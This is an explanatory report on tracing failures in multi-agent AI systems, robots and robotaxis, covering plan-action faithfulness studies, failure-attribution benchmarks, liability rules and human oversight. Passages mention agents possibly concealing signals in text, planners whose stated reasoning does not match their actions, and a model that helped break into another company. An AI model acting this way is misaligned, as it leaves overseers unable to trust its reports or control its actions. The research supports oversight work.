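*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that human language is a poor medium for agents, because the sender has to compress its internal state into words and the receiver has to reconstruct it, with errors that build up over many exchanges. If that is right, companies will have a commercial reason to replace readable messages with something faster that people can't read.

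A structured handoff limits both error and drift. The sending agent fills in fixed fields instead of writing a free-form message. For the medicine, these could be the product code, strength, quantity, shelf, and the database reply that supplied the shelf. Ordinary software could then have compared 14G with the database's 14C and rejected the handoff. The form preserves exact values and their origin but loses anything without a field, such as a note that the customer can't open child-proof caps. A field for reasons would hold free text, which would raise the same doubts about whether the text is faithful.

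Two agents may also mean different things when they fill in the same field. "Urgent" could mean "today" to the pharmacy's agent and "within the hour" to the warehouse's. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing both agents on the same events and certifying a term only if they rarely disagree about it. The agents then base their decisions on certified terms and repeat the test later to detect changes in meaning. This reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models.

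A separate model could also paraphrase every message before delivery. This should keep the plain meaning but remove conventions that depend on exact wording. It might also disrupt signals hidden in ordinary-looking text, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning this way when a task requires it. The paraphraser can make mistakes, so codes and quantities should go in fixed fields, and the log should include both the original and the paraphrase.

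### From camera images to motor commands

With many robots, there is no reasoning text to doubt. A typical vision-language-action model works as follows:

1. It divides each camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers.
2. It converts the words of the instruction, such as "pick up the white box", into numbers too.
3. A large neural network combines all these numbers.
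4. The output is a movement: how far to shift and turn the gripper, and whether to open or close it.

The model controlling the robot arm learns from demonstrations, many of them recorded while a person steered the arm. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements for similar images and instructions, but doesn't require it to produce reasons for those movements. A data recorder can therefore store the images, the instruction and the motor commands, but it has no stated reasons to store. It could also store the network's internal values, but nobody can interpret them in raw form.

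Some newer models write a short plan before the robot moves, such as "the white box is on the left, so move left and close the gripper". A recorder can store this plan, but it helps explain the robot's actions only if the robot follows it. *Do What You Say* (2025) reports that the physical outcome of the movements can differ from the written plan, and proposes comparing the two while the robot works.

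*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's movement depends on its written plan. The test stops the model after each reasoning step, makes it act immediately, and compares that movement with the one it makes after the full plan. A large difference suggests that the missing steps mattered. On simulated tasks, the measure was notably low when the model wrote no plan, which suggests that the robot would have moved in much the same way without one. This is probably because the underlying model learned to act before it learned to write plans. A faster version of the system, which writes and moves at the same time, also generally scored lower, probably because the text lagged behind the movement.

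### A painted cyclist

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested whether a driving model's stated plan matches its path. Their planner describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then outputs a path. They took 66 real scenes from Germany and used an image model to paint in one hazard each, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist. Then they checked whether the text and the path responded:

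| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, with the text accounting for the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, an existing open model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Planner trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner also trained for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

In the scene with the cyclist, the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo's written plan was to yield, but it steered without braking. An investigator who read only the text would have concluded that both reacted sensibly.

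The best planner's path responded to the hazard in nearly a third of the scenes, but in most of those its text did not properly account for the response. Its lead on the strictest measure is also slim, at five of 66 scenes (7.6%) against three (4.5%). None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, and they proposed paths but did not drive them. The same AI model, Gemini, generated the hazards and judged the responses. The experiment is better evidence that a planner's text can fail to match its path than of how often this happens on real roads.

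Training for consistency had a clearer effect on about 20,000 ordinary scenes. The description, justification, manoeuvre and path were all consistent with one another in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for the planner trained only for accurate paths, while the error in the path grew by about 4%. But Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can write a consistent plan and still compute its path some other way. A stronger test would be to overwrite the plan, for example by changing "keep lane" to "turn right", and see whether the car turns.

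### Probes and replay

Researchers can also look for reasons inside the network. A probe is a small program trained to predict a fact, such as whether the gripper is near the bowl, from the model's internal values. The MIND system's labelled features serve a similar purpose. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the robot may not be using it. To find out whether it is, researchers have to change the internal values and watch how the robot moves. In 2025, Häon and colleagues found internal values in two robot models that were associated with ideas such as speed and direction, and altering these values changed how the robot moved.

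Replay tests a suspected cause without opening the network. Suppose a robot arm took the wrong box of tablets, and engineers suspect that it was relying on the colour of the box instead of the label:

1. They rebuild the recorded scene in a simulator and load the same version of the model.
2. They run the original scene many times to check that the mistake recurs.
3. They change only the colour of the wrong box and run it again.
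4. They compare how often the arm takes the wrong box.

If the arm makes the mistake in 60 of 100 runs with the original colour and 15 of 100 with the new one, the formula from the hint test gives at least (60 − 15) / 60, or 75%, as the share of mistakes in the simulated scene that depended on the colour. The engineers can then change the packaging or retrain the model, even if nobody can say what the network computed.

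The result applies to the real warehouse only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that mattered there, including the lighting and the wear on the gripper. Changing one factor can also miss a cause if another factor is enough to produce the same error. If the box's colour and position are each enough to cause the arm's error, changing only one will make no difference, and the engineers will have to change both.

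Replay also requires the model. Anthropic still had its models when it investigated its own security incidents, but METR could not rerun the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just helped break into another company. But it left the investigators with transcripts and no way to test what the agents had written about their motives.

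## Can a failure be traced across agents and companies?

Investigators must identify a system before they can ask why it acted. In the warehouse example, a single trace was enough to identify the order agent. Real traces are often much longer and contain many small, harmless mistakes, and a delivery that involves four companies leaves no single trace.

### Naming the agent and the step

Researchers call this task failure attribution, and most define it by whether correcting a step would have made the failed run succeed. The decisive error is the earliest mistaken step that passes this test, and the responsible agent is the one that took it. In the warehouse, the decisive error is the step where the order agent hands off the wrong shelf number.

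The first benchmark for tracing a multi-agent system's failure to its source was Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It has 184 failed runs, with the responsible agent and step labelled by hand. They tested three ways of using a language model as the judge. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first decisive error, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was about 54% for identifying the agent and 14% for identifying the step.

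Newer models and methods do better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, compared their own method with these three, using the same model, GLM-5.2, for all of them:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

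DeFA first links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. It then marks suspicious steps, follows the links to find where each problem came from and what it affected, and has the model choose among the candidates. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the final answer at step 19 gave five shared films instead of six. The links showed that the table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, and that the second agent had overlooked it. DeFA therefore identified step 16 as the source of the error, which matched the human label.

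DeFA's advantage almost disappears if finding the error to within three steps counts as success, because a model that reads the whole log at once does so nearly as often. That precision may be enough for an engineer who will read that part of the log anyway, but it is not enough to settle a dispute if neighbouring steps belong to different companies.

Failures are harder to trace in long logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic which agent and step caused each failure. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of long logs, which average 29. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs and the right step in 36%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs,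 in which case one log would change a result by more than three percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the internal values of smaller models. With Qwen 7B, a probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the best prompt found it in 14.3%. They conclude that models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. But only the probes learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark, so some of the difference may come from regularities in the benchmark.

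### Planted errors and natural ones

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so a larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, creates them with software that replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects one error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, only errors that turn success into failure are kept. The benchmark contains 12,326 failures with known causes, from 15 agent frameworks.

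Scores on it are much higher than on the original benchmark. On a sample of 300 text runs, DeFA found the right step in 80.3%. Even the model that read the whole log at once found the right step in 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark.

One reason may be that the wording of a single step can reveal a planted error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words in each step. It saw one step at a time, so it could not compare a claim with earlier evidence, but it still found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. In the first system, the recorded reasoning also stops right after the planted error, so anyone can find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning.

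Xu and Gao trained models on that system's labels. These models scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when they were tested with plausible reasoning added after the error. Models without this training lost at most nine points. DeFA didn't have this training, so its high score probably doesn't depend on the same shortcut, but planted errors may still be easier to spot than natural ones. On a different benchmark with both types of error, a word classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while the language model GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones.

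### Kinds of failure and their causes

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied how multi-agent systems fail. They identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 traces and sorted them into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Misalignment, which accounts for about a third of the failures, includes agents that withhold information another agent needs or ignore information another agent sent.

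Three people independently labelled 15 of the traces, and their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two people would agree on half the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed on 94%. People can therefore apply the categories consistently, at least to a small sample. A language model labelled a larger collection, which contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

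Consistent labels can still be wrong about the cause of a failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that Cemri and colleagues also found frequent checking failures in runs that succeeded. A person or model that only reads a finished log cannot tell whether an event caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. Most attribution methods have this weakness because they define the decisive error by what would have happened in a corrected run, but never perform that run.

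Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to restore the system to a saved state, change one thing and continue, much as engineers replay a robot's mistake in a simulator. They also show that a restored system can behave differently from the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

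The saved state omitted the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have trusted a faulty replay. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the differences never changed its final result, so their effect on a real investigation is unknown.

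### Why timestamps can mislead

Within one company, trace identifiers and parent links record the order of steps. An investigator with logs from two companies may have only timestamps to work out the order. An uncorrected quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, and the clock on a badly configured machine can be wrong by minutes. If each company's clock may be off by up to *e* seconds, the timestamps of two events show which came first only when they differ by more than 2*e* seconds.

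In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order that doesn't depend on synchronised clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b* if one of these conditions holds:

- both took place in the same system, and *a* came first there;
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt;
- a chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*.

If no chain connects two events in either direction, the links leave their order open.

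Suppose, in a variation on the wrong-medicine example, that the pharmacy's agent mistakenly orders 10 mg tablets and then sends a correction to 5 mg. The customer receives 10 mg. The two companies' logs contain four relevant events:

| Event | Whose clock | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| A: Pharmacy's agent sends the correction | Pharmacy | 10:03:10 |
| B: Warehouse system receives the correction | Warehouse | 10:02:35 |
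| C: Robot grips the 10 mg box | Warehouse | 10:02:50 |
| D: Pharmacy's agent receives the message "packed" | Pharmacy | 10:04:00 |

The warehouse already had the pharmacy's correction when its robot picked up the wrong box. The pharmacy must have sent the correction before the warehouse received it, the warehouse's log shows that it received the correction before it sent the packing message, and the robot gripped the box after receiving that message. The timestamps wrongly put the grip 20 seconds before the pharmacy sent the correction, which makes it seem that the pharmacy noticed its mistake too late.

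The links also limit how far apart the clocks can be. The warehouse's clock must be at least 35 seconds behind the pharmacy's, or B would come before A. It can be at most 70 seconds behind, or C would come after D. The robot therefore gripped the box between 10:03:25 and 10:04:00 on the pharmacy's clock, which is after the correction.

If the warehouse's log did not contain event B, this argument would fail, because nothing would connect A to C and the correction might have arrived late or not at all. A signed receipt, as in the designs for linked audit records, would preserve the connection even if the warehouse lost its own entry.

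One event can come before another in causal order without causing it. For example, everything the warehouse did after 10:02:35 on its clock comes after the correction, including its work for other customers. Investigators can use the order to rule out impossible causes, but they still have to test the rest.

### Where the chain breaks

Linking events like these requires logs and a way to match them. Log formats differ even among the tools for building agents, so *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, needed separate recording code for each framework. It leaves an automatic translator for later.

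Companies also use different identifiers for the same order. The pharmacy may file it under a prescription number, the warehouse under a picking order and the delivery firm under a parcel code. Unless somebody recorded which numbers refer to the same order, an investigator has to match records by product and time, which is unreliable if the warehouse packs hundreds of similar boxes an hour.

Companies also delete records on different schedules. If the customer notices the mistake after five weeks, the pharmacy probably still has the prescription, but the warehouse may have deleted its camera images after two. The other three companies' records can't replace those images.

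*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a scenario in which nobody sees the full chain. A person approves a request labelled "Update customer record", which involves a second agent calling payment services, a third changing a financial database and a fourth sending notifications. In another scenario, one agent takes the wrong user number from a conversation, and the next agent uses it to look up the wrong person's account. The second agent's log would contain a valid request and a correct reply. If a different company ran that agent, its staff couldn't see the conversation where the error began. The researchers developed these threats with an AI model and had an expert review them, and they do not report either as an actual incident.

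*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less accurately an investigator traces failures without the other side's information. The study collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded everything each agent received and produced. With the full records, an AI judge found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it found them in only 54% and 17%. A pharmacy that has only the messages it received from a shopping agent is in a similar position. Being able to rerun the system raised the score for the step only to 33%, so even with full access the judge missed the right step in most of these failures.

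A customer or business partner usually has no automatic right to see another company's logs. In many countries a court can order a company to produce records once a lawsuit has begun, but the customer first has to know whom to sue, and the records may be gone by then. Companies that work together regularly, under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, could agree in their contracts to let each other see their logs, but the pharmacy has no such contract with the operator of an unfamiliar shopping agent.

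A new EU directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. It covers software, and it lets courts presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered. A customer whose health suffered from the wrong tablets might benefit, but a pharmacy that only lost money could not claim under the directive.

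### Reconstructing a collision

Physical accidents leave evidence that software failures lack. When two vehicles collide, both recorders register the same jolt, and an investigator can use it to align their clocks. If the recorders take ten readings a second, the alignment is accurate to about a tenth of a second. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. This accuracy is often enough to show which driver or system braked first, but it may not be enough to show which vehicle crossed a line first.

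The vehicles' own data may still not answer the most important question. In the 2018 Uber crash, the car's records showed that its software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her. They could not show what the safety driver was doing, which investigators learned from a camera inside the car and a streaming company's records of the driver's phone.

Investigating the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002 required evidence from many more places. Both aircraft had a device that detects other traffic and coordinates manoeuvres to avoid a collision. The devices worked, and the crew of a Russian passenger jet received an instruction to climb while the crew of a cargo plane received one to descend. But an air traffic controller in Zurich, whose screen didn't show these instructions, told the passenger jet's crew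 to descend, and they obeyed him. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The flight recorders could show this sequence but not why the controller had noticed the danger so late. Investigators found that he was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and that maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the aircraft converging and tried to call him, but couldn't get through. The rules on whether a crew should follow the device or the controller were also inconsistent. An investigator of a collision between two companies' robots might likewise need maintenance schedules, staff rotas and the site's traffic rules.

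AI models are still poor at tracing how agents' errors spread. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on records, including images, of 270 failed runs. Agents performed 163 of the runs in simulated physical environments and the rest on computer screens. The models had to locate the error that led to the failure, classify it, cite evidence and trace its consequences. The best combination of model and tools scored 45.5 out of 100 overall.

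That model was much better at citing evidence (75.7) than at locating the error (39.3). The claims in its accounts of how errors spread scored 84.9 for support in the record, but only 15.0 for matching the events that human annotators had identified and 2.9 for matching the links between those events. An AI investigator's account can therefore be well supported and still get the chain of causes wrong. The benchmark tasks were short, with a median of 11 steps in the physical ones, so a real collision might be harder to trace.

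### When no single step was wrong

The Überlingen collision also doesn't fit the definition of a decisive error very well. A different instruction from the controller, a crew that followed its device, or a working telephone could each have prevented the crash. Under the definition, the earliest mistake is the decisive one, though it isn't necessarily the most important.

Sometimes no single correction would have prevented the failure. For example, the pharmacy might order 10 mg tablets by mistake, while the warehouse independently mixes up the shelves and would have sent 10 mg anyway. Each company could then truthfully argue that the customer would have received the wrong medicine even without its own mistake.

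Experts disagree about ordinary software failures too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three specialists who examined 289 logs differed on which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One specialist might expect the agents to search the web first, for example, while another would accept an attempt to solve the task with code. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts blame them. It reports that models sampled several times recovered this range of opinions well, and argues that earlier low scores came largely from benchmarks that accept only one answer.

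The choice of rule can also move the blame from one company to another. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the earlier mistake. Suppose the warehouse sends the pharmacy's agent a photo of every box for approval, and the agent approves a photo of the wrong tablets. The warehouse is responsible if the earliest mistake counts, but the pharmacy is responsible under Chen and colleagues' rule, even though the records are the same.

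Some failures happen because nobody took a necessary step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looks for the earliest change to a database after which the correct result can no longer be reached. If there is no such change, it classes the failure as an omission and marks the point where the agent gave up. That point shows an engineer when the run ended, but the agent may have had many earlier chances to do the missing work.

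In other cases every agent acts reasonably on what it knows. Two sales agents might each see that one box is left and promise it to different customers. Both read the stock count correctly, but no agent was tracking reservations. *Global Coherence* (2026) studies failures of this kind and reports that they disappeared once the missing information had an owner, but not when the models' reasoning was changed. A reservation system would fix the example, and blaming either sales agent would not reveal that. The higher prices at German petrol stations are a harder case, because each program may have done what its owner wanted.

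### Assigning responsibility in advance

If investigators often can't identify one responsible step, lawmakers can decide beforehand who has to pay, as Srinivasan argues they should in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Much of the current law assumes one system with an identifiable developer. Since January 2026, for example, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. But the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among three companies whose agents caused the harm together.

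Older rules don't fit well either. The law on component parts assumes that somebody chose the parts, but an agent may choose another company's agent while it works, without any person knowing. Srinivasan would require a log at every handoff, with the agent's identity, its developer, its instructions and its output, and suggests three possible rules for liability. Suppose the wrong tablets cause £10,000 of harm:

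| Rule | What the customer can do | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Claim the full £10,000 from any of the liable companies | The companies divide the cost among themselves |
| Proportional fault | Claim from each company only its share | A court needs evidence of every share |
| Presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent | Claim from that developer first | The developer can try to prove that another company was at fault |

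Proportional fault depends most on a complete trace, so it would help least where records are missing. The presumption gives the developer of the orchestrating agent a strong reason to keep good logs and to avoid partners that don't. But the wrong-medicine example has no obvious orchestrator, because the shopping agent started the chain and the pharmacy's agent brought in the warehouse and the delivery firm. A small developer might also be unable to pay, or might deal only with a few large companies to limit its risk.

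Similar rules already work elsewhere. Since 2015, card networks have generally charged losses from counterfeit cards used in American shops to whichever side, the shop or the bank, had not adopted chip technology. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured by an insured self-driving car, so victims don't have to wait for anyone to analyse the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

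Rules set in advance make tracing less urgent for the injured person, but the insurer still needs the records to recover its money, and the manufacturer needs them to prevent another crash. The rules also require somebody to recognise that harm has occurred, which is difficult when each customer loses only a few cents, as with the petrol prices.

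## Can human supervisors keep up?

Most of the evidence so far concerns failures that have already happened. To prevent a failure, a person has to notice the problem while there is still time to act, and companies increasingly ask one person to supervise many machines. Reid and colleagues write that multi-agent systems can fail when oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. Whether this happens depends partly on how many machines each person supervises and partly on human attention.

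### How many robots one person can run

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple measure called fan-out. If a robot can work alone for a time *N* and then needs a person's help for a time *I*, the number of robots that one person can run is at most

*N* / *I* + 1

The person can help *N* / *I* other robots while the first one works alone, and the "+ 1" counts the first robot. If a warehouse robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, a person can run ten of them.

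A similar calculation shows how many staff a fleet needs. In an invented example, 3,000 driverless cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes 40 seconds to handle. That makes 3,000 × 40 = 120,000 seconds of work every 7,200 seconds, which keeps about 17 people busy on average. If each car requests help every ten minutes instead, the same work arrives every 600 seconds and keeps 200 people busy.

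Even in the first case, 17 people would struggle, because requests don't arrive evenly. A standard formula for telephone call centres gives the expected waits if requests arrive at random and vary in length around an average of 40 seconds:

| People on duty | Chance that a car has to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91% | 109 seconds |
| 18 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 34% | 4 seconds |
| 25 | 4% | 0.2 seconds |

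When staff are almost fully occupied, a small increase in requests can turn short waits into long ones. A company that wants quick answers therefore has to pay people who are idle part of the time.

These calculations also assume that people switch between machines instantly. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell estimated how many drones one person could control, counting the time a drone waits while its operator works out what is happening, deals with other drones or fails to notice that it needs help. Including these delays lowered the estimates by up to 67%, mainly because of the time lost when operators failed to notice.

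### What robotaxi companies disclose

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their driverless vehicles from a distance. Most said these people give advice and can't drive the vehicle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate its trucks. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

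Waymo's reply to the senator describes how its remote assistance works:

1. A car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request.
2. Software passes the request to a free assistant with training for that type of question.
3. The car keeps making its own decisions and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.
4. If it doesn't, the assistant answers the question or suggests a path.
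5. The car checks the suggestion against its sensor data and can reject it.
6. The assistant returns to the pool and may help a different car next.

Nobody watches a particular Waymo car continuously. The company says that its assistants answer a car's request for advice in "a matter of seconds" on average. In February it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for just over 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. By October the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

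A ratio of one person to 43 cars could be ample or dangerously low, depending on how often the cars need help. If each request took the invented figure of 40 seconds, 70 people would be fully occupied once every car needed an answer every 29 minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret but said that its cars now make fewer requests per mile.

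Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car failed to catch the assistant's mistake.

### Distance and delay

Messages take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's American centres, and about 250 milliseconds between a car and the Philippines. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. If an assistant in the Philippines takes two seconds to answer, the car receives the answer about 2.5 seconds after sending the picture, when it is almost 35 metres further on.

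This is why a remote assistant can't be responsible for avoiding a collision. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard on what is safe for remote assistance. The companies report typical delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, though delays can be much longer on a bad connection. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case is 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

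A car that has stopped to wait for advice is less sensitive to these delays. A long queue at the assistance centre affects it far more than an extra tenth of a second on the network.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day.

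Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

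Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during which they could not proceed without outside help. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, at least 63 according to the SFCTA.

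The delays also affected emergency services. The SFCTA reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm a team that is normally large enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of 800 cars usually asks for help once every two hours and each request takes 40 seconds to answer, which keeps four or five people busy. In a power cut, traffic signals go dark and each car asks every two minutes, so answering promptly would take about 267 people. If only 70 are available, a car will wait more than five minutes for each answer. Waymo has not published how many requests its cars made or how long each took, so outsiders can't make this calculation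 for the real power cut.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Almost six hours passed between the first dark signals and the suspension, which supports his view. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. These changes address the cause of the surge, but only another large power cut would show whether they are enough.

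Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points out in a post for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so an assistant might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Fan-out has the same weakness because it assumes that one robot's trouble doesn't affect the others. An alert for dark traffic lights would not have helped on 4 July 2026, when, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks.

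### The Uber crash in Tempe

A remote assistant waits for a machine to ask for help. A safety driver in a test car has to notice problems that the machine hasn't reported, possibly after hours in which nothing went wrong. That was the driver's job in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The victim, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

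| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision but held back from braking hard |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the steering wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second pause before braking to prevent sudden braking after false alarms, and relied on the driver to act in the meantime. It also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

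The driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two to one, which removed the person who might have noticed that the driver wasn't watching the road.

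### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents can ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate does not show that users were careless. Judging their attention would require knowing how many of the harmful requests they approved.

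Many users stop approving individual actions. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each action to intervening when something looked wrong. That can work if they are watching and can recognise the problem.

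Interviews suggest that many developers don't watch their agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. Live monitoring was rare, and most developers never proactively looked at the agent's reasoning.

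Reviewing the result was the most common topic, and also hard. One developer compared agent-written code to someone else's handwriting. Asking the agent for a correction meant reviewing everything again, because it might have changed other parts of the code too. The developers therefore used shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the agent had sometimes written the tests.
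- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut removes supervision where the person is least able to notice a mistake. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Others were stricter in areas they knew well, and one approved every line because colleagues relied on knowing exactly what the code did.

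The study did not measure how many mistakes these shortcuts let through. Its participants mostly gave agents small, quick tasks, so reviewing only the result may have been reasonable. This approach is riskier when an agent works for hours, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### Automation bias and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Those with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, although the gauges showed them clearly.

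Experienced people are better at resisting an AI system's wrong suggestions, but they still often err. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

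Attention also fades within a single shift. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second.

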